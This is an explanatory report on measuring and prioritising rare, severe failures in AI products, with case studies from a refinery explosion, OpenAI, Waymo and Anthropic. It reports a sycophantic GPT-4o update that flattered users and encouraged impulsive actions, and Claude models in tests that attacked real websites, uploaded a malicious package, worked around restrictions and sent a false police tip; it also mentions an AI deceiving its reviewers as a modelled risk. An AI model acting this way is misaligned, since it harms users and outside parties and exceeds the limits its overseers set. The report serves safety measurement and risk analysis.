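Importance sampling can seriously underestimate a risk if the altered version rarely fails in some of the ways the original does. Suppose half of the office assistant's wrong deletions happen because it misreads a name, and half because it works from an outdated list. If the altered version misreads names more often but almost never works from an outdated list, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. Nothing in the sample would reveal the problem, because all the deletions in it would have reasonable weights.

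Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the altered version to fail more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested their method mainly on an artificial kind of failure, in which a particular word or word fragment appears in a short text, because they could calculate its true probability. On GPT-2 Small, which is much older and smaller than today's models, they estimated probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth. Training each altered version took another 38,400 samples, but ordinary sampling would have needed tens of millions for similar accuracy.

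Training a model to use a particular word is much easier than training it to delete the wrong record in a realistic way. For complex failures, Yang and colleagues suggest training the altered version towards something that must happen before the failure can occur. For the office assistant, they could train it to issue more delete commands of any kind, then count only the mistaken ones. Their early experiments suggest this can work, but that the estimates get worse as the training target becomes broader than the failure.

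Changing the definition of a failure can also make an estimate wrong, and teams often revise their categories as they read. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small model that writes stories. When they lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, the true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused samples collected under the old definition, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low, because its altered version of the model had produced too few of the stories that counted as failures only under the new definition.

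Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. At intervals, a program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly. It copies answers in the rarer groups, drops some from the common ones, and adjusts the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. When they reused these samples under the new definition, three of the four versions they report gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

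### Estimates of zero

An estimate of zero may only mean that the method didn't find the failure. Yang and colleagues tried a search method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) on events with known probabilities. It was accurate for moderately rare events, but it never produced a case of those rarer than about one in 100,000, so it estimated their probability as zero even though they were possible.

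The harm from an underestimate depends on how the team will use the estimate. If the office assistant's developers underestimate deletions, a customer may lose data, while if they overestimate them, they may do a few days of unnecessary work. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compare methods using a score that lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and that still works when an estimate is zero.

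They tested three very small models, with one to four layers. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their own method did best on two of the models and almost tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) could do better, because it tended to overestimate. A team deciding whether to build a confirmation step for deletions might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the risk.

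### Searching for failures on purpose

Many developers look for rare failures by searching for inputs that cause them, which is called red teaming. This can find failures that random testing would almost never reach. But the number found depends on how hard and cleverly people searched, so it isn't an estimate of how often users will run into failures. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by covering the wrong inputs.

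OpenAI's own figures show how far results on difficult tests can differ from rates in real use. Williams and colleagues compared results on the company's "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave, with rates after release. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers to the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, but in real use they fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. For extremist content, the unsafe rate on the prompts was 0.0% for both models, while the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

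Across the GPT-5 releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, and replayed conversations did so in 12. The prompts are still worth keeping because they can test for severe failures too rare to appear in a replay.

A search for failures can estimate how often they occur if researchers track how unusual their inputs are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those that produce the most extreme answers. They then make small changes to these prompts, keep the most extreme again, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent about the most extreme one in 1,000 random prompts.

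Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. The method needed as few as 200 test prompts and no access to the models' internals. However, the prompts were strings of word fragments chosen using random numbers, not messages that people would normally write. The researchers therefore warn against treating the results as rates in real use. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

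A team with records of real use can combine searching with counting. Suppose testers discover that the office assistant sometimes deletes the wrong record when two customers have the same name. The developers check their logs and find that one request in 2,000 involves a shared name. They run 1,000 such requests on a copy of the database, and the assistant deletes the wrong record in 20. The estimated rate is 2% of one in 2,000, or one in 100,000 requests. If they had run 1,000 random requests instead, they would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing even one of these deletions. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future replays, which would oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

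This estimate covers only deletions caused by shared names, so the total rate of mistaken deletions could be much higher. The developers could add other causes as they discover them. But neither this approach nor importance sampling can estimate the rate of a harm that nobody has defined as a failure.

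## Case reports of severe failures behind good routine figures

Reports describe several organisations that had reassuring figures shortly before, or even during, a serious failure. Such a failure may be too rare to turn up in a sample, nobody may have measured it, or people may have seen it and given it a low priority. The best-documented case is from an oil refinery, and four more recent ones are from AI companies.

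### The Texas City refinery

Slips, falls and vehicle accidents at a refinery usually hurt one worker at a time. Leaks, corrosion and excess pressure can cause explosions that kill many people. Engineers call the prevention of such explosions process safety. BP judged process safety at its American refineries mainly by the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, BP's version of this rate counted a death the same as any other injury.

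In July 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City told a senior executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever.

Six days later, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate alarm failed to go off. The liquid escaped through a stack that had no flare to burn it safely and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed within 40 metres of the equipment.

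The injury rate did not reveal the danger because it mostly reflected other kinds of accident. Records of leaks would have been a better guide, since incidents in which the refinery's equipment leaked or spilled its contents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. There had also been eight earlier serious releases from the same stack, and the refinery's owners had investigated at most two of them as safety incidents. These near misses involved the same equipment and hazard as the disaster, unlike most of the minor injuries in Heinrich's ratio.

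Managers had also received explicit warnings. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager told them that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents so far that year. He noted that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's executives had considered intervening further, but a vice-president later said they held back because injury rates had improved.

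A change to bonuses may have made this worse. In 2003, BP stopped counting completed process safety tasks towards bonuses at the refinery. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to this change. The federal workplace regulator also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from sites like Texas City.

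After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. It added that other companies did the same.

The panel recommended that BP track both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Leading indicators, such as the share of inspections that staff complete on time, measure whether safeguards are working, while lagging indicators count failures such as leaks. The panel also wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for better incident reporting and a board member with expertise in process safety. By the time the panel reported, BP's head office was monitoring several of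 the new indicators.

Leading indicators can mislead too. Staff at Texas City often ticked off safety steps that nobody had carried out, so a count of completed forms would have shown no problem. The panel said it was too early to know whether BP's improvements would work.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release tests. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, personality, and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's own experts also tried the model, and a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users compared ratings, preferences and usage for the new and existing versions.

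The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the users' reactions against the testers' doubts and released the update.

The new version flattered people. It also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a possible safety risk for people who were emotionally dependent on the model or had mental-health problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

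None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test. People often like being agreed with, so a trial that measures approval may give a sycophantic model a higher score than an honest one.

Training had a similar bias, because the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If a team both trains and tests a model on users' approval, the test is unlikely to reveal the flaws in approval as a measure.

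OpenAI missed this fault more because it wasn't measuring it than because it was rare. OpenAI hasn't published how often the fault occurred, but two days of ordinary use revealed it, so someone looking for it in 100 conversations would probably have found it. A larger trial with the same ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update.

The testers' doubts are harder to judge in hindsight. Some testers were mainly concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it doesn't report in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they often did, the decision to release this update was more reasonable than it now looks.

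OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing and letting some users volunteer to try new versions early. The commitment to act on qualitative evidence could also help with the next fault that nobody has a test for.

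### Small percentages of a very large number

A rate that looks negligible can still represent many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of users showed signs of a mental-health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The last column of the table multiplies each share by that number.

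| Possible signs of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. They count people in difficulty, not mistakes by ChatGPT, and they aren't evidence that ChatGPT caused the difficulty. To estimate the expected loss, a developer would also need to know how often these people get harmful answers and how much harm those answers do.

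OpenAI published failure rates only for deliberately difficult tests. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its new version of GPT-5 met the company's guidelines 91% of the time. If it failed in 9% of real conversations, 108,000 people a week would get a bad answer when they might be planning suicide. The true number should be lower because real conversations are usually easier than the test. A 1% failure rate would still affect 12,000 people a week. Those failures would involve only about one message in 200,000, which is around the limit of what OpenAI says it can measure by replaying old conversations.

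By the rule of three, a small team would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT messages for a 95% chance of seeing one that suggests psychosis or mania. A program can scan that many quickly, so OpenAI could measure these conversations once it decided to look for them. Until October 2025, its standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental-health emergencies.

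Scanning for such rare messages can greatly overestimate how common they are. Suppose a program catches 90% of the messages that suggest psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 100,000 messages with ten real cases, it would find nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms. A team that counted every flag as a real case would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 11. OpenAI gives a similar warning and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

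The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good answers, retrained the model and added the two missing subjects to its standard tests. It estimates that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. The improvement was sometimes larger on the difficult tests. For psychosis, mania and related conditions, failures fell by 89% on the test, from 73% to 8%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the guidelines leave room for disagreement.

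OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations but gives no new estimates of how many users are in crisis. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, the number showing them each week would have grown by at least 150,000, and monitoring the percentage would not have revealed the increase. A California court had also grouped several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, which was still at an early stage.

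### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its cars with human drivers by counting crashes. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He said this while announcing a software recall, which Waymo was filing because its cars had been illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children.

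Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. No car hit anyone, but some that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus.

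Even an accurate crash rate can't reveal this failure until somebody gets hurt. The cars could hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still handle one dangerous situation badly. Even a count of all traffic violations might give it little weight, because stopped school buses are a small part of city driving.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the problem on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. The federal investigation began separately that month, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

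The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured it that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that Waymo hadn't updated yet. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Ten of these happened after the letter, or about one a week, even though schools were closed for the holidays for part of that time. There had been 14 between August and the letter, only slightly more than one a week.

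One incident in January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. A remote worker in Michigan was asked whether it was a school bus with active signals and wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A team that grouped these incidents under "passes stopped school buses" would have at least two causes in one category, and the November update targeted only one. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so it isn't clear that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers in this situation.

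In November 2026, the regulator began to examine whether the recall of 2,895 vehicles had worked. Most of the incidents it knows about happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the eight school months after it, most would have happened after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to under 4. The public can't work out the real rates, because the total is hidden from the published version of the regulator's filing.

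Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but many incidents don't lead to citations. When Waymo filed its recall report, it knew of 12 related citations, while Austin's schools alone had counted 19 incidents.

### Claude's actions outside its tests

Evidence of a failure can also be in records that nobody has read. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it can carry out cyberattacks, in exercises that are supposed to run in a closed simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that some models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during these exercises. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

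According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models had been told they had no internet access. Success in an exercise would normally count as a sign of skill, and someone who saw only the score couldn't tell that the target was real.

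Random sampling would almost certainly have missed these runs. If ten of the 481 million transcripts contained an attack on a real system, a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. But Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts, and if all ten were among those, a random sample of 100,000 from that set would almost certainly include several. Knowing which kind of test to search would then have made the incidents more than 3,000 times as common among the transcripts searched.

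That search would not necessarily find other unintended actions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had also acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

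Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably prompted no complaint that would have alerted Anthropic. A search for hacking could also easily miss a completed web form. A program that listed every message or form sent to an outside website during a test would probably have found the tip much sooner, just as the office assistant's developers could search their logs for delete commands.

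Anthropic considers the impact of the October incidents minimal. In its assessment of the earlier attacks, it says that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide their actions. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. And because the assessment is about cyberattacks, it offers little reassurance about actions such as sending a false tip.

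Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a direct control, of the kind missing from the serious construction accidents. But without live access, it is harder to learn how a model behaves on the real internet, where customers will use it.

### Three reasons for a miss, and what would fix each

Reading more traces would help only if a failure was too rare to appear in the sample. Of the five cases, only Anthropic's clearly involved such a failure, and even there, searching the right tests worked far better than a larger random sample would have. The crises among ChatGPT users would be too rare for a small team to find by reading traces, but not for OpenAI.

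Collecting more of the same data can't reveal a failure that the data doesn't measure. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, which more thumbs-up ratings could not have replaced, and Waymo needed to count illegal passes as well as crashes. The difficulty is knowing what else to measure. In these cases, OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy and Austin's schools had videos before either company changed its measures.

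A team may also see a failure and rank it too low. BP had counted leaks and predicted a death in an internal plan, and one of its managers had explained why people ignored rare accidents. Better measurement would have added little. BP needed a rule requiring someone to act when leaks rose, even if injuries were falling, such as a limit that managers couldn't offset with good results elsewhere.

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same failure. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, and it also gave the testers' doubts less weight than the users' ratings. A team reviewing its own failure can tell which reasons applied by checking the traces, tests and reports it had at the time. If the failure appears nowhere in the traces, the sample was too small or came from the wrong place. If the traces contain it but no test or category covered it, nobody was measuring it. If someone had reported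 it, the problem was how the team set its priorities.

### How often good figures mislead

These reports are good evidence that a severe failure can develop behind good routine figures, and they explain how it happened in each case. They can't show how often it happens, because people rarely write reports about cases where the figures were good and no disaster followed.

Suppose companies release 1,000 updates with good test results and later have to withdraw 10 of them. They also release 100 updates despite poor results, and have to withdraw 20. The tests are very informative, because an update with poor results is 20 times as likely to need withdrawing. But a third of the withdrawals followed good results, and a collection of those ten cases could make the tests look worthless. To see how informative the tests are, a researcher would need records of the 990 updates that had good results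 and caused no trouble, as well as the failures.

The Baker Panel's work is a partial exception, because it examined all five of BP's American refineries, not just the one that exploded. It found serious weaknesses in process safety at all of them, while BP's injury rates had been improving. The injury rates were therefore misleading about the other four refineries too. But five refineries with one owner are too few to estimate how often such weaknesses lead to an explosion.

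The selection also affects which of the three reasons appears most common. Investigators can write a detailed report only if someone notices the failure and enough records survive. A refinery explosion meets both conditions, and so does a flattering chatbot with 500 million users. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses, to people who don't realise that the software caused it, may never be written up. Being too rare to sample could therefore be a much more common reason than its single clear example here suggests.

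A better estimate would require companies to record their test results before each release, then follow every release for the same length of time and count the severe failures, whether or not anyone had complained.

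## Interviews and written rules: how teams weigh severity against frequency

Companies rarely publish how they decided which failures to fix, so researchers have interviewed the people who decide. Engineers in older industries have also written rules for weighing severity against frequency, and some AI researchers have borrowed them. We can learn from these sources how teams say they choose or are supposed to choose, but not how much harm their choices prevent.

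### What Apple's engineers look for

For *Angler* (2023), Robertson, Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked on machine-learning products at Apple, such as image classifiers and recommendation systems. The interviewees learned of possible faults from users' complaints, from specialists who tried to make a model fail, and by comparing users' requests with the training data. One interviewee showed an app to other people and discovered that the model put every photo containing a hand in the same class. The standard tests had missed this because hands and that class also occurred together in the test photos.

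A single complaint doesn't show whether a fault is systematic, so the interviewees collected similar examples into a small targeted test, which Robertson and colleagues call a challenge set. The interviewees used these tests to judge what caused a fault, how widespread it was and how much it affected users. The right examples can be hard to find. In one case, beard length seemed to matter, but the data recorded only whether a person had a beard.

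Interviewees prioritised faults that affected many users, happened often or gave users a particularly bad experience. They didn't describe a formula for combining these criteria. One manager asked the people who checked the model's answers to flag anything offensive or egregious, because some mistakes were much more offensive than others. Another wanted to help the users who had the worst experience. Severity could also affect the choice of fix. For an offensive error, a team might prefer a quick remedy, such as blocking certain words, to waiting for new training data.

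Robertson and colleagues then built Angler, a program for exploring challenge sets, and watched seven people who worked on Apple's translation products use it. They had to decide which English sentences most needed checking by professional translators, who are expensive. The participants knew too little Spanish to judge most of the translations themselves.

Angler groups sentences that share either a visible fault, such as a number that changes in translation, or a topic that is uncommon in the training data. Five participants first sorted the groups by estimated quality or unfamiliarity, and four of them also preferred larger groups. Preferring larger groups is close to ranking by frequency, but nobody relied on the figures alone.

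After reading the sentences, participants changed their minds about what to fix. Some groups of sentences turned out to be mostly spam or automated messages. Participants considered how much was at stake in the conversation, and whether an error would offend or mislead the user. A wrong date could easily mislead someone, while an obvious error might mislead nobody but still damage trust in the product. Participants also wanted translators to spend their time on complicated errors, because engineers could fix simple ones, such as changed numbers, by generating more training examples.

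Some disagreements were about values. One participant would have put small businesses ahead of sexual content, while another saw no reason to treat sexual content differently if users were translating it.

The study doesn't show how much frequency people would give up for severity. Robertson and colleagues asked them to divide an imaginary budget of 2,000 sentences between the groups, but most were reluctant to give numbers. Nobody had the chosen sentences translated to check whether they contained the worst errors. Angler also showed only the 100 largest unfamiliar topics, which works like a support threshold. If only a few users asked about drug overdoses, that topic might never appear.

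### Teams that build on language models

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on language-model products in fields such as health care, law and education. One interviewee said evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". Another, whose product summarises clinical conversations, said one wrong word could negate an entire report.

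One interviewee starts with possible harms instead of traces. He lists events that must not happen, works out which hazards could lead to them, turns these into requirements and writes tests for each one. This method, called system-theoretic process analysis, can cover a failure that has never occurred, but only if somebody thinks of it.

Teams didn't always fix the faults they found. Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell which part of the system was to blame. One interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product whose answers had too little support in the customer's documents, and nobody answered. Another said that when tests reveal problems late, teams release the product anyway and are left with "known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". Similarly, BP's managers knew about leaks but didn't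 act. If a team agrees before testing which result would stop a release, it at least can't postpone that decision until the deadline.

Teams that can't measure rare failures can instead limit what an agent is able to do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of deployed agents. Some agents could only read data, and others proposed actions for an engineer to carry out. In the survey, 68% of agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so the current figure may differ. Such limits can make many failures less severe, including some that nobody anticipated.

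People also checked the outputs of 74% of the surveyed agents. Some teams had a language model rate its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. This works well for doubtful cases but can miss mistakes that get a high confidence rating. If the office assistant deleted the wrong record and the model rated that action as high-confidence, a 5% random sample would miss the deletion 19 times out of 20.

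### Where to keep human review

Jarmak writes that frequency "informs priority without determining it". A common tool error that the agent recovers from may matter less than a rare mistake in diagnosing a failure, if that mistake invalidates an evaluation. For example, a team that blames the model for failures caused by a broken test may reject a good model and waste weeks repairing it.

Once a team's categories are stable, Jarmak would let a language model label most failures, provided the team has checked the model's labels against experts' labels. People would still review new categories, ambiguous cases, failures with serious consequences, and kinds of failure the model labels badly. A named person should sign any judgement about a cause that changes what the team repairs, whom it holds responsible or how it interprets a test. A minor, temporary failure can keep the model's provisional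 label. If the evidence doesn't establish the cause, the reviewer should leave it unresolved and record what evidence was missing.

She has good reason to be cautious about automated judgements. In a study she cites, which used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, the best program identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A later method identified the decisive step 36.2% of the time on the same family of tests. Both results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

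One difficulty is that somebody has to recognise a serious failure before they can send it to a person. Searching the logs for delete commands would avoid this problem for the office assistant, if a person also reviewed the deletions the model labelled correct.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have a much older method for ranking failures, including ones that haven't happened yet, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It began in military and industrial work, and hospitals now use it widely. A team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways it could fail (failure modes), and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. In *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide “One Bed” model*, a detection score of 10 means that people are very unlikely to notice the failure in time.

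Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000. Suppose the office assistant's developers use the method for two of their categories.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of customer data | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Formatting error | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

Formatting errors score 2.4 times as high as deletions, although deletions have almost 17 times the expected loss. The scores are ranks, so an error with an occurrence score of 8 is more frequent than one with a score of 1, but not necessarily eight times as frequent. The assistant makes formatting errors 600 times as often as deletions, and a deletion does 10,000 times as much harm, but multiplying the scores treats these ratios as 8 and about 3.3.

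If every step on all three scales stood for the same multiple, such as a doubling, the team should add the scores instead of multiplying them. The two failure modes would then tie at 16, which is still wrong for the office assistant, but less wrong than the result of multiplying.

The choice of cut-off can make the problem worse. According to *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, teams conventionally have to act when the risk priority number exceeds 125. The number can't exceed 100 for a failure with an occurrence score of 1, even with the worst severity and detection scores. Under this rule, teams would never have to act on the rarest failures, even those that could kill many people.

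Other teams use different cut-offs. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used 100, partly to keep the list manageable. That cut-off would include the formatting errors and exclude the deletions. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that teams have selected anything from the top 5% of failure modes to all of them, probably depending on their time and resources.

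### The car industry's action priorities

In 2019, American and German car-industry associations introduced an alternative called action priority. A team looks up its three scores in a table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. A high priority means the team must act, a medium one means it should act, and a low one means it can keep monitoring.

Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared the two methods. Nine physicists from cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes, or ways radiation treatment could go wrong. With the older method, they selected those whose risk priority number was in the top quarter or whose severity was at least 8. With the newer one, they selected those with a high or medium action priority. The physicists didn't always agree, so they combined their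 scores in three ways.

| How they combined the scores | Selected by the older method | Selected by action priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone's scores | 24 | 8 |
| Highest score for each factor | 30 | 38 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detection | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues based their main comparison on the last row. They found action priority clearer and more than twice as fast, and thought differences in scoring affected it less. The table gives reason to doubt the point about scoring, because the number selected ranged from 7 to 38 with action priority but only from 24 to 30 with the older method.

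Action priority also left out many severe failures. In the last row, it gave a low priority to 16 failure modes with a severity of 8 or 9, including a machine colliding with a patient. Four of the seven it selected had a severity below 8. This is partly because the row uses the lowest occurrence score that any physicist gave each failure. But the result also shows that a method that gives severity the most weight can still rank a severe failure low if people think it's rare enough.

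14 of those 16 failure modes stayed on the list only because of the older method's extra rule about severity. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* has a similar rule for drug trials. The team selected every failure mode with a severity of 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, as well as the top 70% by overall score. Such a rule is a simple way to keep severe failures on the list, but it doesn't rank them.

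The extra rule also helps when risk priority numbers tie. Ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. In the Ontario study, treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan had a severity of 9, but its risk priority number was 72, the same as for a collision between two parts of the equipment.

Neither method accounts for how many people a fault could affect before anyone notices. A wrong setting on a treatment machine may harm every patient treated before the next check, so Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth score for this. AI developers have the same problem when one faulty instruction affects every conversation. The study didn't compare the lists with later accidents, so it can't show which method selects the right failures.

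### Applying the method to AI

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI. It lists 12 failure modes, from unsupported answers to tests that affect real systems, with causes, warning signs and controls for each. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions and a mistaken target, and one warning sign is an attempt to run a destructive command. The controls include narrower permissions, human confirmation and a way to undo the action. The office assistant's developers could use this entry almost unchanged.

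The table has no numerical scores, so it avoids the problem of multiplying ranks but doesn't tell a team what to fix first. For systems already in use, Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks. The response to a minor risk might be only extra logging, while the response to a serious one could be to pause the agent, block its action or isolate the whole system. A team can then respond to one attempted deletion without waiting for deletions to become frequent.

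*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extended form of FMEA to a more extreme case, in which an AI system learns to deceive its human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and concludes that the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment. Multiplying scores from 1 to 10 would instead make this failure look unimportant, as it did with the deletions.

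### Separate thresholds for severe harms

Several AI developers keep the most severe harms out of the ordinary ranking of bugs. Their safety frameworks name a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set levels at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

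These thresholds depend on what a model can do in tests, not on how often users report a failure. A company may therefore have to act before the harm has happened, and it can't make up for crossing a threshold by fixing thousands of ordinary bugs. The rule works like the limit on deletions, but it applies to a capability instead of a failure rate.

A developer still has to decide which harms need a threshold, and its reasons may be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for prioritising severe and probable risks, but 0% for defining how it models risks. It also recommended that the developer publish more detail about its likelihood and severity scores.

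Asking experts may not shorten the list much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, if current trends continued, 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance above 5% for all 24. A company that kept only the risks with at least a 10% chance under current trends would still have three-quarters of them on its list.

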